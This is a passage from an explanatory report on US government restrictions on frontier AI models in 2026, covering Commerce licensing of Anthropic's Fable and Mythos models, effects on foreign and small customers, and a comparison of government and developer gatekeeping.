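Some of Glasswing's partners were based abroad, but the June 26 exemption covered only US institutions. Anthropic said it was working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the others but couldn't promise a date. So a European water company that Anthropic had judged important enough to protect had to wait for officials in Washington and had no obvious way to make its case to them.

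European officials told Semafor they were frustrated by this dependence. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) interprets the dependence as a deliberate policy, in which allies get access in return for helping the United States win the AI race. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US officials had reviewed them. The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch, so the delay could deprive developers of a useful outside check and annoy an ally.

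Small American companies were at a disadvantage to large ones. A list of 20 customers, or even 100 institutions, is unlikely to include a ten-person security firm. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), large AI developers had also read the framework that would govern their next releases, while most open-source developers had not. Open models are excluded from the review, but their developers still don't know where the government will set the threshold for a closed model they might build later.

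The June order did address part of the problem by directing the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. If the department does this well, it could help some small organizations that a developer would never have put on its own list.

### What applies in December 2026

Commerce's license requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended on June 30. Anthropic reopened Fable on its own services the next day, and customers could call it on Bedrock by July 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the current version is available to the public directly and through all three large clouds. OpenAI's main GPT-6.2 models are also on general sale. The insurer's staff don't have to pass a nationality check to use any of these models, although both developers still refuse to serve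 some countries.

Customers apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic involves the government in its review only for the highest tier. This suggests that officials no longer approve every Mythos customer, but neither Anthropic nor the government has published an agreement confirming this.

The voluntary review apparently still exists under the June order. Its rules were still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Customers therefore can't tell whether the next major model will come out for everyone at once, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Microsoft's cloud, or go first to a list of customers.

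### A government's gate and a company's

| | Developer | US government in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Its contracts and terms of service | A disputed reading of export law, and requests |
| Information | The model's abilities, the customer's documents and traffic | Classified tests and intelligence about foreign governments |
| Accountability | Lost business, and whatever review it chooses to offer | Courts, Congress and elections |
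| Time to reverse | Set by the developer | 18 days for Anthropic's models, 12 for GPT-5.6 |

The main weakness of the June directive was the lack of a clear law behind it, which a government needs to turn customers away, although a developer can simply refuse to sell to most of them. Strictly, Trump's promise not to require licenses only limits what one section of the June order authorizes, and Commerce acted under different laws. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the directive contradicts that promise, but it is more persuasive about the effect on other companies. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat the government's next request as optional.

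The government's greatest advantage may be its information. An intelligence agency may know that a respectable-looking customer is a front for a foreign army, which Anthropic couldn't learn from a registration number. By Anthropic's account, though, the evidence officials gave it for the June directive was verbal and concerned a jailbreak rather than a customer's hidden ties. Anthropic and independent testers knew more about jailbreaks than the government did.

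In principle, a government is also more accountable than a company. Legion LegalTech could take Commerce to court within eleven days, and Kessler had to answer questions from Congress, whereas a firm that Anthropic removes from its verification program has no published way to appeal. Secrecy removes much of this advantage, because a company can't challenge its absence from a list if it doesn't know who is on the list or why. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving only one political party early access before an election. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the published rules wouldn't reveal it if it had. The think tank also mentions the administration's long dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, which makes the possibility of retaliation harder to dismiss.

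The government can act surprisingly quickly. Commerce's spokesman pointed out that the department had dealt with its concerns about Mythos in two weeks, while Anthropic took about six months to open its own closed list to applications. But a developer usually announces a restriction before a model comes out, whereas Commerce shut down one that people were already using. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the license terms again. An insurer can plan much more easily around a model it doesn't have yet than around one it may suddenly lose.

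Even the critics mostly accept that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic wants a statute to govern that power through a transparent process based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Under rules like these, Commerce could still have acted on June 12, but it would have had to show Anthropic its evidence and defend the ban on foreigners before a judge.
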